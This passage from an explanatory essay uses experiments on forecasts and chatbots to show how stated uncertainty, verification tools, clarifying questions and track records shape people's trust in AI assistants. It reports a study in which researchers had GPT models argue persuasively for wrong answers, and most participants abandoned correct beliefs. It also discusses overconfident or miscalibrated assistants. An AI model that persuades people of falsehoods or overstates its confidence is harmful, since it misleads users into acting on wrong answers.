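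A product can also offer to check an answer for the user. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try an AI health assistant that gave them false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Participants saw a small warning icon, a button they had to press to verify the answer, a button they could choose to press, or none of these. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that trust fell only among people who pressed a button, and that nearly half of those given the choice pressed it.

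People who chose to press the button may already have been more doubtful, although the compulsory version makes this less likely to be the full explanation. All the information was false, so the experiment can't show whether the button would have protected trust in a correct answer.

The cost-loss rule gives another reason to make checking easier. In the tram example, a five-minute check was worthwhile only if the chance of error was above 25%. If a button or a link to the right timetable cut the check to one minute, the threshold would fall to 5%, so a traveller facing a 15% chance of error should then check. This works only if the button does more than query the same model again.

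### When a question is better than a hedge

Sometimes an assistant is unsure because it doesn't know what the user means or needs. Suppose it knows the visa rules but not which passport the user holds. If 85% of the people who ask don't need a visa, "I'm 85% sure you don't need one" may be well calibrated, but the assistant could remove the doubt by asking which passport the user has.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured a side effect of clarifying questions in a study of 180 people who used an assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences and followed their answers. Each person received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement the person had been told to meet. For example, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock themselves,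 then recommend one that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People were more satisfied with the assistant that asked questions, and they accepted more of its recommendations, whether or not these were faulty. Some of the increase was sensible, because the recommendations matched their preferences better. But satisfaction with one part of the answer seems to have made them less watchful for errors nearby. People accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part that a question had covered, compared with 43% when it was elsewhere.

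An assistant should ask when the user can supply the missing fact, but an answer to one question doesn't settle the others. Zheng and colleagues used requirements that users could check by rereading their own brief. The assistant could make checking easier by putting each requirement next to its recommendation: "You need it within a week. This option takes two weeks."

### When should an assistant decline to answer?

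An assistant can also withhold a claim it doubts. If it withheld the 40 answers marked in the earlier example, the user would avoid 24 errors but lose 16 right answers. If the user checked those 40 answers instead, they could avoid the same errors and keep the 16 right answers.

Declining makes more sense when people are likely to act without checking. Suppose a right answer is worth *g* to the user and a wrong one costs *l*. If the user will follow whatever the assistant suggests, the rule for guessing on a test that penalises mistakes applies, and the assistant should answer only when

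$$p > \frac{l}{g+l}$$

where *p* is the chance that the answer is right. If the right dose of a medicine saves a phone call worth $5 and a wrong dose does $500 of harm, the assistant should be more than 99% sure before it gives one. Otherwise it should send the user to a pharmacist. For a film's release date, where a mistake costs almost nothing, a guess with a clear label may be more useful than silence.

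There is little direct evidence on how people respond when an assistant declines to answer. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which removing incorrect information from answers could raise trust. In another study they cite, highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but made people more likely to reject correct answers. Neither result settles whether people make better decisions when the assistant leaves something out. An assistant that does so should tell the user, who might otherwise take the answer as complete.

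### Rewriting an answer that hedges everywhere

Suppose someone with a two-hour drive asks what they should know before visiting the town museum on Monday, and the assistant replies:

> I think the museum is in the old town hall, though I could be wrong. It probably opens at 10, and it may be open on Mondays, but opening hours can change. Tickets seem to cost about £8, and children might get in free. There should be a lift. I'm an AI and can make mistakes, so please verify all of this before you travel.

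Every claim sounds doubtful, but the assistant's estimates are very different. A phone call to the museum would take five minutes:

| Claim | Chance that it is right | Cost of a mistake | Worth a call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is in the old town hall | 99% | A 20-minute detour | No |
| It opens at 10 | 98% | Up to an hour's wait | No |
| It opens on Mondays | 70% | Four hours of driving | Yes |
| Tickets cost £8 | 97% | A few pounds | No |
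| Children get in free | 97% | A few pounds | No |
| There is a lift | 97% | Little, for someone who can use the stairs | No |

Only the Monday opening justifies a call, so the assistant could write:

> I'm only about 70% sure that the museum opens on Mondays, so there's about a 30% chance that you'd find it shut. The hours I found are for the summer and may be different now. You could phone or check the museum's website before you set off. If it's open on Monday, it opens at 10. It's in the old town hall and has a lift. Tickets cost £8, and children get in free.

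The doubt comes first because the other details are useless if the museum is shut. It is written in the first person, like the hedges that reduced agreement in the earlier medical experiment, and comes with a reason and two ways to resolve it. Nobody has tested this rewrite against the original, but each addition has some support from the experiments with U-Lens, sources and verification buttons.

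If errors in the five plain statements in the second paragraph are independent, there is about an 11% chance that at least one statement is wrong. The assistant leaves them unmarked because checking each would take more time than it is likely to save, but that can change with the user. For someone who uses a wheelchair, a missing lift could waste all four hours of driving, so checking would be worthwhile if the chance of error was above 5/240, or about 2%. For the lift, it is 3%. If the user has mentioned a wheelchair, the assistant should mark the claim about the lift too, and the user can check both claims in the same phone call.

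## What happens to trust after a wrong forecast or a wrong answer?

When an assistant is 97% sure of answers such as "the museum has a lift", about three in 100 will be wrong. A visitor who uses a wheelchair would discover the mistake on arrival and might never ask the assistant about access again, while a visitor who always takes the stairs would not notice it.

Experiments on weather forecasts and AI answers suggest that people who see how things turned out become warier of a source that is often wrong, while those who don't mostly trust it as before.

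### Warnings that come to nothing

Forecasters have long worried that false alarms teach people to ignore warnings, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Such an effect could explain why the road-salting students abandoned a computer aid whose advice was always sensible. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) tested the idea with a new version of the game in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*.

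Salting now cost $1,000 and the penalty for an icy road was $5,000, so salting was worth the cost whenever the chance of frost was 20% or more. The aid used that threshold for some of the 354 students in the analysis and a lower or higher one for others, which changed the number of false alarms. Half the students with the aid also saw the chance of frost. Everyone played the same 60 nights, 18 of them with frost.

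| Aid recommends salt at | Recommendations | False alarms | Frosts missed | Expected cost per night, advice only | Expected cost per night, advice and probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 56 | 38 | 0 | $1,084 | $1,028 |
| 20% or more | 45 | 29 | 2 | $1,050 | $991 |
| 30% or more | 30 | 18 | 6 | $1,033 | $994 |
| 40% or more | 15 | 8 | 11 | $1,042 | $997 |

Students with no aid and no probability had an expected cost of $1,084, so the advice with the most false alarms was worth nothing. LeClerc also measured how much the advice raised agreement by comparing the choices of students who saw it with those of students who didn't. Advice at the 20% threshold raised agreement by 16%, while advice at the 10% threshold, which produced more false alarms, raised it by only 5%. False alarms therefore reduced compliance moderately, but they weren't the only reason students disregarded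 the advice. The aid with the fewest false alarms had no influence, perhaps because it missed 11 of the 18 frosts.

Raising the warning threshold from 20% to 30% removed 11 false alarms but made no significant difference to decisions, trust or compliance, although warning less often is a popular remedy. Adding the chance of frost to advice based on the 20% threshold worked better. It cut the expected cost by $59 a night, and students followed the advice more. Their average trust rating also rose, from 2.42 to 2.83 out of 6, though that difference could be due to chance.

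Showing the probability may have helped because most of the false alarms weren't mistakes under the cost-loss rule. A student who sees only "apply salt" before a mild night may conclude that the aid was wrong, but one who also sees a 25% chance of frost has less reason to. More than half of the warnings were false alarms even with the most cautious aid, so the experiment can't show how people treat a source whose warnings usually come true.

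### False alarms about tornadoes

Tornado warnings have a similar record. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015) reports that 74% of US tornado warnings over a five-year period were false alarms. Field evidence is mixed on whether false alarms make people less likely to take shelter.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared parts of the United States and found that tornadoes caused more casualties where false alarms had been more common. A cry-wolf effect would produce this pattern, but casualty figures don't show who heard a warning or what they did about it. Trainor and colleagues also describe a 2015 analysis by Ripberger and others that linked false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker hypothetical response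 to future warnings.

Within a month of each storm, Trainor and colleagues asked people what they had actually done. A county's real false-alarm rate helped to predict whether people had protected themselves, but it didn't predict how common they thought false alarms were. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) also found no link between real and perceived rates in the south-eastern states. Unlike Trainor and colleagues, they found that the real rate didn't predict protective action, and that people who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter.

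It is odd that a false-alarm rate could change people's behavior without changing their beliefs about the rate. People may adjust their habits without keeping count of false alarms, or counties with many false alarms may differ in some other way that affects behavior. The field studies can't separate these explanations because false alarms weren't randomly assigned to counties. A cry-wolf effect for tornadoes is plausible, but the evidence doesn't establish its size.

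One reason for the confusion is that nobody tells the public when a tornado warning was false. Trainor and colleagues point out that people have to judge from the weather around them and that they disagree about what counts as a false alarm. Someone who spends half an hour in a basement may never learn whether a tornado touched down five miles away.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters have nevertheless raised their threshold for warnings, which produces fewer false alarms but more missed tornadoes. In the salting game, a manager who obeyed the aid every night would have paid $55,000 in total at the 20% threshold and $60,000 at the 30% threshold, because the extra missed frosts cost more than the salt saved. An assistant that puts warnings on fewer answers likewise raises fewer false alarms but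 misses more errors. Giving the probability avoids this tradeoff, since each user can then apply their own threshold.

### Is it worse to change a forecast or to get it wrong?

A forecaster who learns that an earlier forecast was too high can correct it and look inconsistent, or leave it alone and risk being wrong. In October 2016, forecasters in western Washington predicted extraordinary winds for a Saturday. Burgeno's *The Effect of Forecast Inconsistency and Explicit Uncertainty Estimates on Trust* (2022) reports that later model runs made such winds much less likely, but the forecasters didn't downgrade the public forecast. The storm weakened and moved out to sea, and the forecasters faced wide criticism for the forecast they had kept.

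*The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users' Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023) compared the two risks in an experiment with 398 students. For each of 130 imaginary school districts, students saw Monday and Tuesday forecasts of Wednesday's snowfall. They advised the school to close if they expected at least 6 inches, learned how much fell, and rated their trust in the forecasts. Most of the figures came from real forecasts for a 2017 storm in the eastern United States. Half the students also saw the chance of 6 inches or more.

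The odds of a lower trust rating rose by about 15% for each inch by which Tuesday's forecast missed the actual snowfall, but fell by about 7% for each inch the forecast had changed since Monday. Burgeno and Joslyn had expected revisions to lower trust. They suggest that a revision may instead have alerted students to the uncertainty and made them more cautious.

The surprising increase in trust needs confirmation, because Burgeno's three earlier experiments, which used smaller and more uniform changes, found that revisions lowered trust. But in all four experiments, revising a forecast did less damage to trust than being wrong, so a correction is justified whenever the new forecast is likely to be more accurate.

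Stating the probability again helped slightly. Average trust was 3.99 out of 6 with it and 3.82 without it, and errors lowered trust slightly less. This probably works only if the probabilities are reliable. In one of the earlier experiments, the snow reached the level in question half the time regardless of the stated chance, and including the chance made no difference.

An AI assistant may also give one answer today and another tomorrow. But a new snow forecast uses newer measurements, and people seem to understand that it is usually better than the old one. An assistant's answer might change because it has found better information, because it happened to generate a different reply, or because the user objected. Only the first is a good reason to prefer the new answer, and the user can't tell which it was unless the assistant explains:

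> Yesterday I said the museum opens on Mondays, but I was using the summer hours. I've now found the winter hours, and it's closed on Mondays until April.

This gives the user the same reason to accept the change that a newer forecast does. The snow experiments don't show how people would react to an assistant that reversed its answer without giving such a reason.

### What five confident mistakes can do

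In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), participants played a betting game with a simulated AI. On each of 60 questions, they saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, decided whether the answer was right, and bet up to 10 cents on their decision. They then learned whether the answer was right. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

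One group saw confidence figures that followed the same pattern throughout. A second group saw that pattern for ten questions, then five questions that the AI got wrong with 70–100% confidence, then the original pattern again for 45 more. Bets averaged 7 cents in the first group and 5 cents in the second. After the five errors, the second group earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents in the first, because they distrusted an AI that was once again as reliable as before.

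The team also varied the number of confident errors:

| Confident errors | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Earnings per question after the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8 cents | 92% | 5.3 cents |
| 1 | 6.4 cents | 88% | 4.8 cents |
| 3 | 5.9 cents | 82% | 5.0 cents |
| 5 | 5.3 cents | 90% | 4.0 cents |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 86% | 3.7 cents |
| 9 | 5.8 cents | 84% | 2.9 cents |

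A single error had no significant effect on how much people bet. After five errors, people eventually judged the answers almost as well as those who had seen none, but they still bet less on their judgements. They seem to have recovered their ability to read the AI's figures sooner than their willingness to act on them.

Some of that caution was reasonable. On the ordinary questions, every answer with a stated confidence above 55% was right. By question 15, a typical person in the five-error group had seen about five right answers and five wrong ones above that level. Nobody told them that the bad run was over, and they would have needed to see many right answers to tell that it was.

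Dhuliawala and colleagues call the ordinary figures calibrated, but answers given at "60%" were right every time and answers given at "40%" were always wrong. The figures were inaccurate as percentages but separated right answers from wrong ones very well. A person who accepted everything above 45% and rejected the rest would have judged about 91% of answers correctly, and the group without errors judged 89% correctly. People in that group could work out what the AI's numbers meant in practice because they saw the result every time, much as a user with a record of assistant C's answers could relabel its "80%" as 40%.

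Another group saw five correct answers given with only 10–40% confidence instead of the confident errors. They lowered their bets less than the people who saw confident errors, but afterwards earned hardly more, at 4.2 cents per question. Understating confidence therefore harmed trust less but reduced earnings nearly as much, which is another reason for assistants not to do it.

### Labels before and after the truth

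Warren and colleagues tested more realistic displays on 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, about caring for a snake plant, a simple physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent bubble, icons for its sources, sources with matching language, or nothing. People rated the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and rated it again.

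Before people learned which answers were right, the confidence displays had small effects on their judgments. On a five-point accuracy scale, they rated answers shown with high confidence at 3.77 and those shown with low confidence at 3.62. The same people rated right answers at 3.77 and wrong ones at 3.62. The displayed confidence therefore affected ratings as much as correctness did, even though the researchers had assigned it at random.

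Once people learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer significantly affected their trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points after a high-confidence display and by 0.41 after a low-confidence one.

Warren and colleagues conclude that a confident error breaks an expectation that the display itself created. One of their interviewees found a low-confidence error less disappointing: "at least I understood that it was low confidence". But the difference in the experiment is small, and part of it may arise simply because high-confidence displays tended to produce better ratings at the start, which left more room for ratings to drop.

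The experiment ended after people saw one answer from the chatbot and then learned the truth, so it can't show whether they would have followed the chatbot's next answer. It does suggest that learning the truth has a much larger effect than a label. It leaves open what happens to the many users who never learn the truth.

### When nobody says who was right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and got about half of them right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, one at a time, and could change their answers after each conversation.

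In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and the participants were students at one American university. The team told the model which answer to argue for, true or false. To give the model a track record, the team had it argue for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with one group, and for the wrong answer in all four with another. In the fifth conversation, the model always disagreed with the participant, and the team measured how many people switched to its answer.

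| Experiment | Fifth question | Told the right answer each time? | Switched, after a model that had always been right | Switched, after a model that had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 people) | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 people) | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 (420 people) | One they were sure of, and right | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | One they were sure of, and right | No | 38% | 48% |

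(The first two experiments also had groups whose model had been right half the time, and half the participants in the third saw a one-line hint instead of having a conversation.)

People learned to resist the bad adviser only when they got feedback. The gap between 48% and 38% in the last row isn't statistically significant, so it isn't evidence that people prefer an adviser who is always wrong, but there is also no sign that four wrong answers in a row made them warier. The third experiment randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so differences between groups of students recruited at different times can't explain the result.

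Jones and colleagues describe the 67% as people learning to trust a helpful model, but on that question the model was arguing for a wrong answer. Two-thirds of these people gave up a correct belief that they had held with about 95% confidence. Feedback had taught them a sensible rule, to follow an adviser who has been right, but on this one occasion the adviser was wrong. A track record can show people how far to trust an assistant in general, but only doubt expressed about a particular answer can warn them that it may be wrong.

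Even without feedback, people noticed some signs that the model was unreliable. In the first four conversations of the second experiment, the reliable model persuaded people in 83% of disagreements and the unreliable model in 53%. Afterwards, people also estimated that the unreliable model had made more errors. Yet the two models were equally persuasive on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answers, but not sure enough to conclude that the model was bad.

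Even with feedback, people's stated willingness to follow advice didn't match their behavior. In the first experiment, people rated their likelihood of following the consistently wrong model's advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, though they had just followed it 61% of the time.

The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, who were other participants given the same instructions to persuade. All 263 people who made the decisions received feedback. The first time an adviser disagreed with them, before either kind of adviser had a track record, GPT-5 changed their answer 83% of the time and human advisers did so 50% of the time. On the last question, GPT-5 persuaded them 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right only half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%.

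Trust in the AI therefore seems to begin high and fall when people see mistakes. One comparison that Jones and colleagues added later suggests that a perfect record can also raise trust somewhat, but the evidence for a fall is stronger. If this pattern holds, users rely on an assistant without first seeing it give good answers, and they may keep relying on it if they don't notice its bad ones.

Several features of these experiments could exaggerate the problem. Nobody earned money for being right, the five conversations were short, and the model was trying to persuade people, unlike an ordinary assistant that makes an honest mistake. The result shows that people don't discover an adviser is unreliable from confident conversation alone. But the team didn't test advisers that stated how likely they were to be right. People without feedback might still have avoided the worst errors if the model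 had said "I'm only 55% sure" about those answers.

### How far do the weather findings carry over?

In the road-salting and snow experiments, participants learned the temperature or snowfall after every decision, so some of the findings are much safer to apply to AI than others.

People don't need feedback to use a probability in a single decision. Someone who reads that there is a 30% chance the museum is shut can decide to phone, even if they never learn how accurate the assistant's estimates are. The evidence that odds improve decisions should therefore carry over to AI assistants, provided that their odds are accurate.

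Learning to correct for inaccurate odds requires feedback. People in the betting game could do it because they saw 60 results in a row. If an assistant's "85%" answers are right only 60% of the time, someone who asks it about trams every day will probably notice, while someone who asks about pensions may not find out for 30 years. Jones and colleagues add that real outcomes often have several causes. A failed job application doesn't prove that the assistant gave bad advice about the covering letter. Some questions, such as those about history or relationships, may never get a definite answer.

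Some wrong answers are also easier to discover than others. A visitor who is wrongly told that a museum is open finds a locked door, but one who is wrongly told that it is shut stays at home and never discovers the mistake. An assistant that errs towards "shut" will therefore look more reliable than one that errs equally often towards "open", even if both spoil the same number of plans. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 81% of users said they had received false or inaccurate information from a chatbot in the past month, but they could report only the errors they had noticed.

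AI users are therefore more like people who live with tornado warnings, whose impressions of accuracy bear little relation to the real record, than people who check yesterday's rain forecast. An overconfident assistant may not lose its users' trust, so a developer can't assume that an assistant is well calibrated just because its users haven't complained.

### What could replace rain on the window?

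A published track record is the most direct substitute for seeing a system's results first-hand. Jones and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied more on a system when researchers described it as more accurate, so people respond to a record they haven't witnessed. To help people judge an individual answer, the record should show how often answers at each level of confidence were right, with separate figures for subjects such as travel and medicine. Ideally, an outside body should choose the questions and mark the answers, because a developer could pick questions that suit its model.

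Users could also build a small record of their own. The product might occasionally pick a past answer at random and offer a link to a source that settles it. If a user checks ten answers given at "85%", an assistant that is right 85% of the time will get at least eight right about 82% of the time. An assistant that is right only 60% of the time will get at least eight right about 17% of the time. Ten checks can't measure accuracy precisely, but they will often expose a serious exaggeration.

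The cost-loss rule undervalues such checks because it counts only their benefit for the current answer. If the assistant's estimate of a 15% chance of error is right, checking a tram takes five minutes and saves three on average, so ten checks waste about 20 minutes. If the true chance of error is 40%, each check saves eight minutes and the user also learns to check similar answers in future, which is worth risking 20 minutes.

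The choice of which answers to check has to be random, because people who check only the ones that look suspicious will miss the fluent, plausible errors, which they most need to know about. The check also has to use an independent source, such as the tram operator's timetable.

For some questions, the assistant could ask the user afterwards what happened. "Was the museum open on Monday?" takes a second to answer, and replies from thousands of visitors would give the developer a rough record of how often the assistant was right. People who stayed at home because the assistant said the museum was shut wouldn't know whether it was, so the developer would need to check some of the "shut" answers separately.

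These proposals are untested as ways to improve reliance on AI assistants. Jones and colleagues compared definite feedback after every answer with no feedback, so it isn't clear how much an occasional check or a published table would help. A personal record is also too small for serious decisions. In the visa example, relying on the assistant without checking made sense only if the chance of error was below 1.25%. To be reasonably sure of that from experience, the traveller would have to check about 240 similar visa answers and find every one correct, which would take much longer than reading the embassy's website once.
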